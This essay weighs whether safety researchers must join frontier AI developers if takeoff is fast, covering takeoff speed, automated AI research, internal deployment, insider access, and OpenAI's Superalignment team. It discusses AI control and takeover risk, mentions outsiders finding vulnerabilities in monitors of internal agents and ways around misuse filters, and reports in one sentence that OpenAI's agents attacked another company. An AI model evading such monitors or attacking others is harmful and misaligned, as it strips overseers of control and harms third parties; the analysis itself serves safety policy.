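# Must Safety Researchers Work Inside the Leading AI Developer if Takeoff Is Fast?

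## Fast takeoff and what it means to work inside an AI developer

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems under human control and working towards the ends their makers intended. Some safety researchers work at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Others work at universities, nonprofits and government institutes. Where they ought to work depends partly on how fast AI will improve. The argument for working inside a developer is that if capabilities jump within weeks or months, only the staff of the company where the jump happens will see the new systems and have any chance to change how the company trains them. On this view, safety researchers who want to have an influence should already work there.

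The question is pressing now because developers have begun to hand AI research over to AI. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Anthropic's model Claude "led" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to figures that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel cites in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Someone who takes a job this winter may be choosing where they will work when AI takes over the rest of that research.

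### Two ways to time a takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI's influence on the world grows from small to overwhelming. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long they last. According to a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A slightly wider definition of fast is more useful for deciding where to work. It covers any rise from roughly human-level AI to far stronger AI within days to months, which is too quick for institutions to respond at their usual speed. A regulator that needs a year to write a rule would be too late whether the rise took three days or three months.

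Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI models on human feedback, defines takeoff speed by economic growth instead. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. This test is attractive because statisticians already measure output, whereas people can disagree about when AI became "roughly human-level". Even a slow takeoff would involve much faster growth than today's, since doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year and the world economy now grows at about 3%.

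An essay on the forum LessWrong, *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, contains a small model that makes the point. Suppose AI can substitute perfectly for human workers, so that total output is simply AI output plus human output, and suppose AI output triples every year. With human output held at 1, the figures come out like this:

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
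| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 50% |
| 5 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 100% |

The first one-year doubling comes between years 4 and 5. Over the four years before it, output rose from 1.01 to 2.00, just short of a doubling, and any ordinary growth in human output would push it past one. By Christiano's test, this is a slow takeoff. AI would still go from a third of human output to three times human output in two years.

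Christiano thinks the real disagreement is about what happens before very powerful AI arrives. On the slow view, weaker systems will already have transformed the world by then, so governments and the public will have had plenty of warning. But the output test can miss what happens in this period, because a model that a company uses only for its own research adds almost nothing to world output until the company sells something the model made possible. A takeoff could be far along in a few buildings while growth figures had barely moved. Elapsed time is therefore the better measure for deciding where safety researchers should work.

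### The research feedback loop

A fast takeoff could happen if AI automates the research that improves it. A developer trains a model that can do part of its researchers' work, such as writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. With that help, the researchers find better training methods sooner. Those methods produce a stronger model from the same chips, and that model takes over more of the research, so the next round goes faster. In the conversation *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, described the extreme case, in which the stock of chips and real-world data stays roughly fixed but AI learns to use it so much more efficiently that ten years of progress happen in six months. People in the field call this a software-only singularity.

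Whether the loop runs away depends on how much a faster researcher speeds up the whole enterprise. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked through the sums after colleagues at METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Cotra treats a model's overall capability as a product:

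effective compute = training compute × compute multiplier

The compute multiplier is the gain from better algorithms. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they must improve more than twice as fast as before to double the rate of overall progress. If chips and algorithms had each supplied half of past growth, for example, and chips kept their old pace, algorithms would have to contribute three times as much as before to double the total. Cotra settles on a range of two to three times.

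Finding better algorithms takes labour, and it also takes experiments, which need chips of their own. If the two matter equally, a standard formula from economics (the Cobb–Douglas function) gives:

speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

With no extra chips for experiments, doubling the speed of research takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Researchers also use up the easy ideas first, so each later gain takes more work, and AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that AI currently speeds up labour tenfold, close to the twelvefold that Anthropic staff report informally. This is as if each researcher had ten working days in every calendar day. Ten times as many researchers would achieve much less, because they would have to coordinate.

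These numbers depend on the assumptions. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the safety research nonprofit Redwood Research, guesses that a fivefold speed-up of labour would be enough to double overall progress. Self-reports are also poor evidence. In a spring 2026 survey, Anthropic's researchers put their own speed-up from a new model, Mythos, at about fourfold, but Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* cites an earlier METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought 1.6-fold likelier, which Todd converts into overall progress only 1.2 times as fast. METR, which had internal data, gave a far higher estimate than that in the autumn.

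The need for chips slows the loop, and so does the unevenness of AI's abilities. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Efosa Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's own figures, in which agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running a trained model). OpenAI also expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of how much its researchers use agents. Patel, on the other hand, argues that much of AI research resembles the parts of mathematics where AI has done best, those where a computer can check the answer. A developer mostly needs to know whether a new recipe trains a better model, and it can find out by running the recipe. This seems right for the search for better recipes, but it applies less to choosing which questions to pursue, which people at OpenAI still do.

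Forecasts differ accordingly. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives more than even odds that a loop of this kind will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil gives 10 to 20% and has a median date of 2040 for full automation. Patel expects such systems by 2030, while Ramez Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) argues the sceptic's side. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Forbes Australia, November 2026), Christiano told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that the risk of an AI takeover within three years is high. He was warning about AI systems seizing control, not predicting a date for takeoff, though Erdil names him among those who put more faith in the software-only loop. Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed that the gap between their probabilities matters less than it looks, since even the lower one calls for a plan.

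### Why the strongest models are in the building first

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model in its own work, often before or without public release. The company's researchers can start using a model as soon as it finishes training, while customers wait for safety tests, product work and enough chips to serve them all. The feedback loop adds a commercial reason to delay release, because rivals could buy access to the company's best research tool and use it in their own work.

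People outside the leading developers already see less of AI progress than people inside. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models can argue that the pace of progress has not changed, apart from one jump at Mythos, but that this argument fails once the internal models are included. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, another name for the loop.) He also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who estimates that the companies run their models with something like 10,000 times the computing power of an ordinary user, so even the same model does more inside the companies than outside. Anthropic concedes in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development.

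In a slow takeoff, a two-month lag between internal use and release is a minor problem. In Erdil's extreme case, with ten years of progress in six months, two months would contain more than three years of progress at the old rate. The newest public model could be several generations behind the one doing the research.

### Degrees of being inside

"Inside" can describe several different positions. In the strict sense, an insider is an employee with access to unreleased models, internal data or decisions, but some people who aren't employees have part of that access.

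| Position | Can see | Can change | Can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior decision-maker | Nearly everything, including plans for chips and releases | Whether to train, pause or deploy; budgets; safety rules | A good deal, and also decides what others may publish |
| Safety employee | Unreleased models, internal data and discussions, within the limits of the team | Training methods, tests and monitoring; can argue against a launch | Work that the company clears |
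| Embedded evaluator | Whatever the access agreement opens up | Nothing directly; can recommend | Own conclusions, after any redactions |
| Outside researcher with special model access | How a model behaves, sometimes before release | Nothing directly; findings may lead the developer to fix something | Findings, on agreed terms |
| Ordinary user | Released models and public documents | Nothing, except through public pressure | Anything |

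In this table, people with more access tend to have less freedom to speak, though not always. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is at the top and has the most of both. In September 2026 he published an essay that called on the whole industry to slow down, as Kelvin Chan and Kaitlyn Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. A safety employee at the same company may know nearly as much about the models but be far less free to speak about them.

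METR's work at Anthropic that autumn is a good example of the middle of the table. Its team spent 11 weeks with internal performance data and interviewed about 15 employees, but it lacked unrestricted access to the company's systems and unreleased models, as Ben Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. In September 2026, while METR's team was still at work, Anthropic announced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* a plan to give embedded evaluators from several organisations access comparable to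 that of its own risk assessment teams.

An evaluator influences the developer indirectly. When METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it published its view that the evidence there was inadequate to support the conclusion, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public text. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes an evaluation and risk assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before the model's release. Outside researchers with special model access see less than evaluators do.

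METR has therefore occupied two rows of the table, and a person's employer does not determine which row they are in. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic project and never saw the unredacted report. Cotra wrote that essay with the same access as any careful reader of public documents, yet concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which the company had not yet announced.

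### Some people, most people, one person

People who urge safety researchers to join a developer often conflate two claims. The weaker claim is that some safety staff must be inside. It requires only that certain jobs, such as altering a training run while it is under way, can't be done from outside, and a modest number of people could fill those jobs. The much stronger claim is that most safety researchers should be inside. It requires that the next recruit add more at a developer than at a university, an evaluator or a government institute, even after earlier recruits have taken the posts where access matters most. Evidence that outsiders see little directly supports the weaker claim, but it bears on the stronger one only if the work left for outsiders is also less valuable.

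Similarly, which job one researcher should take is a different question from how a whole field should divide its people. A researcher with a job offer can ask about their counterfactual effect, the difference they would make compared with what would happen if they declined, and can treat everybody else's choices as fixed. A field cannot, because if a hundred researchers follow the same good advice, the places they leave empty out, and the advice is bad by the time the last of them acts on it. A sensible split for the field, say 60 inside and 40 outside, also doesn't determine which group any one person should join, since that depends on their skills, their offers and who would replace them.

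Uncertainty about takeoff speed also affects the field and the individual researcher differently. If the field accepts Erdil's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance of a fast takeoff, it can place some researchers where they would be needed in that case and have the rest prepare for a slower one. A single researcher can hold only one job at a time and may not have time to change it if takeoff is fast.

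## The argument that only insiders can act in time

The case for working inside a developer compares how fast AI capabilities jump with how fast people can respond. The argument has six premises.

1. The jump is shorter than the time outsiders need to respond.
2. The danger shows first in systems that the developer has not released.
3. The developer controls the means of response: training runs, model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, without which nobody can run or alter it), computing power and release decisions.
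4. Insiders who care about safety can use those means, and will.
5. Those insiders work at the developer where the jump happens.
6. Their presence does not do more harm than good.

The conclusion is that safety researchers must be inside.

Premises 1 to 3 are mostly about what outsiders can't do. They could all be true even if nobody responds in time, so the argument also needs premises 4 to 6. Later sections test those premises, along with the claim that only insiders can act in time. People with only part of an employee's access complicate that claim, and *Let's have more partial insiders* argues for having more of them.

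The claim that safety researchers must work inside the leading developer is fragile because it depends on six premises. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all six are true would be about 26%. They aren't independent, though, and some become less likely as others become more likely. A shorter jump makes it more likely that outsiders will be late, but it also gives insiders less time to do anything useful.

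### Who makes the case

Few people defend all six premises in one place. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), an early career guide from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that helps people choose careers that do good, is now mainly of historical interest. When 80,000 Hours revised it in August 2024, it thought that companies might build transformative AI "in the next few decades". The guide's verdict was "it's complicated", and its main argument for safety roles at these companies was access to stronger models, more computing power, better information and better collaborators.

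80,000 Hours' newer advice is more urgent. *What should you do next?* tells staff at frontier developers that they have influence that "may disappear soon". But this advice is for people already inside, and it urges them to use their position while they have it. Two of its three examples, Jade Leung and Daniel Kokotajlo, left OpenAI. Leung became chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute, and Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project.

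Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research makes a more modest case in *Ten people on the inside* (2025). He imagines a careless developer with only ten employees who worry about misalignment, and argues that "ten is much better than zero". He wants every major developer to have at least some such staff, which is a much weaker position than saying most safety researchers should become insiders. The discussion under the essay includes the point that one more person matters far less at a company like Anthropic, which already employs many people who would put reasonable safety measures in place.

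Many people who accept the first premises, that the jump will be fast and hidden, recommend something other than a job at a developer, such as regulation or a pause. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by the evaluation group Apollo Research, predicts that the most advanced systems will first go to work inside the companies that build them, and calls for rules on internal deployment. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (September 2026), written by people inside and outside the companies, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, warns that automated research could compress years of progress into months or less, and addresses its recommendations to governments. On the day it came out, Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reported a similar warning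 by AI pioneers. Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), and wants developers to pause.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that insiders need 2 months to notice a danger, study it and act. Outsiders need 9, because they have to find out about the danger, study it with less access, and then persuade somebody who can act. The jump lasts from the first sign of danger inside the developer until the moment when action no longer makes a difference. A group is in time if:

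response time ≤ length of the jump + advance notice

With no advance notice, three jumps of different lengths turn out like this:

| Length of the jump | Insiders (need 2 months) | Outsiders (need 9 months) |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | In time, with 22 months to spare | In time, with 15 months to spare |
| 6 months | In time, with 4 months to spare | 3 months too late |
| 1 month | 1 month too late | 8 months too late |

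The argument for working inside therefore applies only if the jump lasts at least 2 months but less than 9. In a longer jump, outsiders also have time to act. In a shorter one, even insiders who start work at the first sign of danger are too late, so only earlier preparation can help.

A fast takeoff could fall inside the band or below it, so someone who used to expect a six-month takeoff and becomes convinced it will last a week should think the case for being inside to respond has become weaker. If someone accepts the top of Erdil's range, a 20% chance of a fast takeoff, and assigns half of that chance to jumps of under 2 months, the argument applies with a probability of at most 10%.

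The edges of the band can also move. With three months' advance notice, outsiders would be just in time for the six-month jump. A three-month delay would have the same effect, so insiders could give everyone else time to act just by winning a halt of that length. Preparation shortens the response. Suppose outsiders need nine months: three to find out, four to study the problem and two to persuade someone. If they finished the study before the jump began, they would need only five months and could act within the six-month jump. Insiders who prepared might cut their own time from two months to one, which would be just enough for the one-month jump.

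### Whether the jump is too short for outsiders

Nobody has observed a jump of this kind, though METR has estimated that Anthropic roughly doubled its pace. Lorica notes that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and sees no obvious bottleneck that would keep the acceleration from continuing over the next year. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent research as a whole.

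At double speed, an outsider who takes nine months to respond misses what used to be eighteen months of progress. That is a serious handicap, but it isn't yet a fast takeoff. The argument depends on the acceleration compounding, and forecasts of that are much bolder. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Patel thinks that AI may match the best human AI researchers in as little as a couple of months, and that automation will then compress a great deal of progress into a single year. If the jump took a full year, outsiders who need nine months would have three months to spare. So even some of the boldest forecasts don't clearly put the jump inside the band, though they would if outsiders needed more than a year, as a legislature quite possibly would.

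METR's work gives some idea of how long outside review takes in practice. In early 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, with access to the unredacted text, and published its review about four weeks after the date of the report (METR, 2026). METR took longer to review what Anthropic had written about automated research, both in its review of the February risk report and, in the autumn, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

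| What METR reviewed | Date of the report or models | METR published | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 February 2026 | 12 March 2026 | About 4 weeks |
| Automated research section, first risk report | February 2026 | 8 May 2026 | About 3 months |
| Automated research section, second risk report | Models as of 15 July 2026 | 5 November 2026 | About 16 weeks |

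METR did the last review as part of its 11-week investigation inside Anthropic, and some of the 16 weeks passed before Anthropic had published its own report in August, so the gaps reflect more than METR's working speed. But they leave out the final stage, when somebody acts on a published review to change a training run. For the first two stages, finding out and studying, one to four months seems realistic for outsiders with good access. Outsiders without it would take longer.

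Reporting laws might not alert governments to a fast takeoff in time. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the main laws and bills as they stood in January 2026. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a safety incident, and New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours. Both laws also require quarterly summaries about internal use, but neither has a mechanism for independent verification. A six-month jump would produce at most two summaries, and a one-month jump could fall entirely between summaries. The incident deadlines are short enough for almost any jump, but they apply only after an incident, and a model that steadily makes research faster may never cause one.

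Advance notice weakens premise 1 most, and outsiders already have some. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The company reaches it when overall capabilities improve twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra reports that in early November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. If a jump began in May 2027, anyone who took that filing seriously would have had six months' notice.

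This notice is only general, though. It is enough for a government to start writing emergency rules or for a university group to change its research plans, but neither can examine a model that does not exist yet. Advance notice therefore saves outsiders much more time in finding out about a system than in studying it.

### Whether the danger shows first in unreleased systems

Outsiders can learn about a released product from user complaints, researchers' tests, press coverage and competitors' scrutiny. Internal deployment produces none of these, as Kwon and Casper point out, so regulators learn only what the company chooses or has to tell them. The internal version may also be more dangerous than the one customers get. Companies often use "helpful-only" models internally, which they train to comply with any request, and an internal research system may be able to edit the company's code or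 launch training runs. Staff can keep adjusting such a system week by week, so there may never be a finished version for an outsider to review.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is a small example of what outsiders miss. The public version said AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure was plausibly higher. METR used the private figures to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. Readers of the public version knew the company was below the line, but not how close it was. METR later judged it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. That judgement became public in November.

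Developers can weaken this premise by publishing internal results, as they sometimes do. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, note that Anthropic published detailed benchmark results for Mythos, and reported a large leap in its hacking abilities, before releasing the model. They want developers to publish benchmark scores for their internal models after every major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. In a fast takeoff, the update rule would matter more than the 90-day deadline, because updates would come more often as research sped up, while a 90-day report could arrive after a one-month jump was over. Charnock and colleagues also suggest that companies disclose what share of the computing power they use to run models goes to internal ones. A sudden shift towards internal use would be a warning even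 if the company kept the models secret.

Companies limit such disclosures because they could help competitors. Charnock and colleagues concede that news of a big shift towards internal use could push competitors to automate their own research faster. According to METR, Anthropic described its redactions in METR's autumn report as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Charnock and colleagues would publish summaries and send the sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties. This would let some outsiders see the danger almost as early as insiders do, though they would still depend on the company to send accurate information.

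Insiders may also see a danger first without recognising it. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about how to put it together. If Anthropic's staff, who had all the data and worked with the models every day, couldn't agree on how far AI had sped up their own work, the two months that the invented example gives insiders to notice, study and act may be optimistic. A longer response time would raise the bottom of the band, narrowing the range of jumps in which insiders have an advantage.

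### Whether the developer controls the means of response

This is the strongest of the first three premises, at least for now. A government can order a company to withdraw a product, but an internal model isn't a product, and the company could keep using it for research. The US bill that Kwon and Casper examined, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, can't be enforced against a system that a company uses only internally. The bill would let regulators request code, data and model weights, but they would have to know which company to ask. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data in real time. Chan and Huamani report that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety, so federal policy is unlikely to close the gap soon.

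But the premise describes current institutions, and governments could change them. GovAI suggests several levers that governments could build in advance, including:

- auditors who work inside frontier developers;
- a speed limit on the growth of capabilities;
- monitoring of the most consequential research experiments, with an option to shut them down;
- a requirement that automated AI research take place in secure, isolated environments.

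With a shutdown option in place, an official could halt an experiment without the company's permission. These are still proposals, and a government that started work on them during a six-month jump would probably finish too late. So whether premise 3 holds during the jump depends on what legislators do before it.

The premise is about the developer's control over its training runs, which doesn't give its safety researchers control over them. Premise 4 covers how much of the developer's power its safety staff have.

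The person who fixes a problem also doesn't have to be the person who found it. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to Charnock and colleagues. British and American government testers found ways around unreleased versions of the filters that Anthropic and OpenAI use to block misuse, and the companies used the findings to strengthen the filters. Outsiders did the research that led to these changes, though only the companies could make them. Premise 3 therefore requires someone inside who is able and willing to act on good advice, but it doesn't require the whole research team to be inside.

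### Preparing before a jump and acting during one

The examples so far mix two kinds of work with very different time limits. Acting during a jump means examining a new model, changing its training, restricting its permissions or stopping it, and people need access to the model during the jump to do this. Preparing before a jump means developing safety methods, writing rules about when to stop, passing laws and agreeing on emergency plans. People can do this work at any time before the jump starts, and much of it requires no access to unreleased systems.

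Outsiders have prepared in this way for years. In September 2023, Tom Davidson, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave a talk at Anthropic about how AI could accelerate AI research and what steps developers could take to make a fast takeoff less dangerous. Three years later, METR measured such an acceleration at Anthropic. Shlegeris likewise recommends doing research now on safety methods that a small, poorly funded team could later apply, so that nobody has to invent them during a crisis.

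People who prepare early have to guess what the new systems will be like. A monitoring method that catches a weak model misbehaving may fail against a stronger one, and nobody can be sure until the stronger one exists. A finished method also does nothing until a developer adopts it, which takes time because someone has to fit it to the company's software, check that it works on the newest model and persuade colleagues to put up with any inconvenience. If outsiders finish a method but insiders need three months to install it, the method will be too late for a one-month jump.

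Insiders can therefore still matter in very short jumps, but mainly for what they did beforehand. An employee who spends 2026 installing monitoring, or getting managers to agree on what would trigger a halt, may do more about a one-month jump in 2027 than any colleague who tries to respond once it has started. This is a reason to join early that doesn't depend on the middle band. If very short jumps are likely, safety staff should spend more of their time on measures that will run without them and less on preparing to study the next model.

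### Necessary, useful and sufficient

The first three premises give good support to the claim that inside safety staff are necessary for some purposes. As long as governments lack a shutdown option, only the developer can stop an internal training run, and it's more likely to do so if some of its employees understand the danger. This is close to Shlegeris's position. The claim would hold even if the jump took 24 months, because outsiders would still need someone at the developer to carry out their recommendations.

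Whether it would help for many more researchers to join is a separate question, and the answer depends on which part of the insiders' response is slow. Extra people can share the work of noticing and studying a danger, but they can't do much to speed up a decision by the chief executive. Suppose that, of the insiders' 2 months, noticing and studying take six weeks and getting a decision takes two. If doubling the team halved the first part, the total would fall from eight weeks to five. Doubling it again would bring the total down to three and a half, and no number of recruits could get it below two. The hundredth recruit might still do valuable research, but would do little to speed up the response.

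The claim that insiders would be sufficient is by far the weakest. In the example, they fail whenever the jump takes less than 2 months and they have neither notice nor preparation. They can also fail in longer jumps if they misread ambiguous evidence or managers reject their advice. Outsiders could make up for some of these failures. A government with a shutdown option could act when managers refused, and independent researchers could challenge a mistaken reading of the data if they had access to it.

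## How much a small group of safety staff can change

Safety researchers employed by the leading developer when a jump begins may not have the power to do anything about it. Premise 4 is that insiders who care about safety can and will use the developer's means of response. Whether they will depends partly on how employment affects their judgement, but they also need enough power within the company. An employee can see an unreleased model, but can't stop a training run or take chips from another team unless someone with authority agrees.

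### Ten people at a careless developer

Shlegeris's *Ten people on the inside*, from January 2025, considers one of the least favourable cases in which insiders might still matter. It ranks developers by how much effort they will put into addressing misalignment. The best is so careful that the overall risk would be minimal if every developer copied it, though Shlegeris doubts that companies will reach this standard while they compete. The second is reasonable but in a great rush. The third, where the ten insiders work, is rushed, incompetent at safety measures and unwilling to put much effort into them. It mentions AI risk from time to time but doesn't take misalignment seriously.

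Shlegeris finds this scenario "scarily plausible". The leading developer could be careless, or several developers could be tied, in which case at least one of them would probably be careless. He also thinks too much safety planning assumes a responsible company with a comfortable lead.

The ten could gather concrete evidence of danger to win over their colleagues, put safety measures in place, or do research towards a model that people could reasonably trust with important work. Many start-ups let staff do things without asking permission, which gives the ten room to act. But they have very little political capital, so they must make it easier for the company to leave them alone than to fire them. This limits them to measures that need few resources and don't slow anyone else down, because managers will undo anything that makes other people's jobs harder. The team's own work can be complicated,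 as long as the complications stay within the team.

One commenter on the essay pointed out that a very irresponsible company might stop the ten from looking for evidence of danger, or from publishing it, because it would be bad for business. The commenter thought such a company might also distrust research done elsewhere.

### How much computing power they would get

Shlegeris sometimes imagines the ten safety staff having 3% of the company's computing power. A commenter who had persuaded him to raise the number explained that if the company has about 1,000 researchers, ten of them make up 1%, so 1% is the natural starting point. The commenter thought the ten could get more because some of their requests, such as monitoring how staff use AI inside the company, would look sensible even to people who don't worry about misalignment.

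Another commenter, Rohin, drawing on experience at Google, also started from 1% but lowered the estimate to 0.3%, a tenth of Shlegeris's. Rohin reasoned that safety researchers use less computing power than the teams that build stronger models, and that the company presumably values safety work less than its other researchers' work, because otherwise they would be doing safety work too.

Rohin didn't think this gap mattered much, because a team can do useful safety research with 0.3%. It matters more for measures that have to cover the whole company. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that the company's new system for monitoring its models costs about 20% of the computing power it monitors. If the ten had to pay for a system like that themselves, and spent their whole budget on it, they could cover this much of the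 company's computing:

| Team's share of computing power | Share it could monitor |
|---|---|
| 3% | 15% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 0.3% | 1.5% |

This is only a rough guide, because OpenAI's system is thorough, its cost varies a lot from one use to another, and a cheaper system would cover more. But even at 3%, the ten could monitor only a small part of a large company's work out of their own budget. They would have to persuade the company to pay for the rest, which would take political capital they lack.

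### Whether useful measures can leave colleagues alone

Rohin's main objection was that there are "approximately zero useful things" that don't make anyone's workflow harder. Large companies run on complicated systems under many constraints, and even asking a colleague for information takes their time. Another commenter agreed and added that people at a fast-moving company treat a system as finished once it barely works. Anyone who wants to change it has to offer a benefit that outweighs the risk of breaking it.

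One reply was that Google's systems are more complicated than most, and that the ten would mostly deal with AI the company uses internally, where fewer constraints apply. Rohin allowed one exception, for checking internal AI systems' actions afterward. This would still inconvenience some people, but probably not much, especially if the team combined it with analysis the company wanted anyway. Somebody else suggested choosing safety measures that also improve the product, such as catching failures that would annoy customers.

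Rohin is probably right that nearly every useful measure burdens someone. Colleagues will still accept some measures, because they put up with burdens when they get something in return. But this pushes the ten towards work with a commercial benefit, which the company has its own reasons to do, so their counterfactual effect shrinks. The measures that would matter most in a fast takeoff, such as pausing or slowing research, also get in colleagues' way the most.

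The commenters came closer to agreeing on who the ten would need to be. Several doubted that ten random safety researchers would achieve much, and a defender of the scenario accepted that at least some of the ten would need unusual drive and political skill, which are rare among safety researchers. For someone deciding whether to join a careless developer, skill at getting things past managers may matter as much as research skill.

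### Ways to keep insiders out

A company can also shut its safety staff out without refusing anything they ask for, for example by keeping information within teams. The ten then can't inspect risky work themselves and have to find someone in each team who will do it for them. Rohin thought this could happen without anyone planning it, because information flows badly by default in any fast-moving organisation of more than 1,000 people, and managers have to work hard to improve it.

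A company could also reserve its strongest models for senior staff, and might have good reasons to. After OpenAI's agents attacked another company in July 2026, OpenAI isolated much of its research computing and reduced standing access rights in its research systems. Those changes were meant to contain AI systems and keep out attackers, but a company worried about theft or leaks could restrict its own staff's access in similar ways. A junior safety researcher employed by the company could then have less access to the newest model than an embedded evaluator with a good access agreement.

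The most serious possibility for a fast takeoff is a small secret project. Research automation could let a company continue with a tiny core group, and its leaders might tell nobody else because they fear leaks or want to seize power. Suppose the group has 20 members drawn at random from 1,000 researchers. If ten of the 1,000 are seriously worried about misalignment, there is an 82% chance that none of them is in the group. If 100 are, the chance falls to about 12%. This favours having many concerned staff, but leaders who wanted secrecy wouldn't choose at random and could leave out anyone they expected to object. Automation also weakens staff outside the group, because a threat by a hundred researchers to resign has less influence once AI does most of their work.

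The company might also stop hiring people like these ten if its managers come to see everyone who worries about misalignment as a source of trouble.

### The Superalignment team

OpenAI's Superalignment team shows how a much stronger group than Shlegeris's ten can fail. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced the team and gave it four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. The company said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to this work over that period.

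The safety team never got close to the promised 20%, according to half a dozen people who spoke to Kahn for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024). OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and the team's share was always far below 20%. Researchers could ask for more between budgets, but senior managers routinely refused. Nobody had settled how to count the 20%. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1 or 2% a year at first and most of it at the end. Tech Brew reports that a 2026 investigation by *The New Yorker* put the team's share at around 1 to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

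Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares, and OpenAI didn't respond to his questions. But Leike publicly confirmed the main point when he resigned, writing that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and struggling for computing power. OpenAI later said that it had always meant the 20% for safety work across the company. The announcement partly supports this, since OpenAI committed the computing power to the problem and said it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI also called the new team its "chief basic research bet", which is hard to reconcile with so many refusals.

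Superalignment had about 25 people when it ended. If they got 1 to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, ten people at the same rate would get 0.4 to 0.8%, which is nearer to Rohin's 0.3% than to Shlegeris's 3%. Superalignment also had a public promise and a cofounder behind it, and the ten would have neither. One commenter on *Ten people on the inside* argued that 3% of a developer's computing power is probably more than OpenAI ever promised. This holds once a year's computing budget is more than two-thirds larger than what OpenAI had in July 2023, because the promise, spread evenly, came to 5% of that 2023 total each year.

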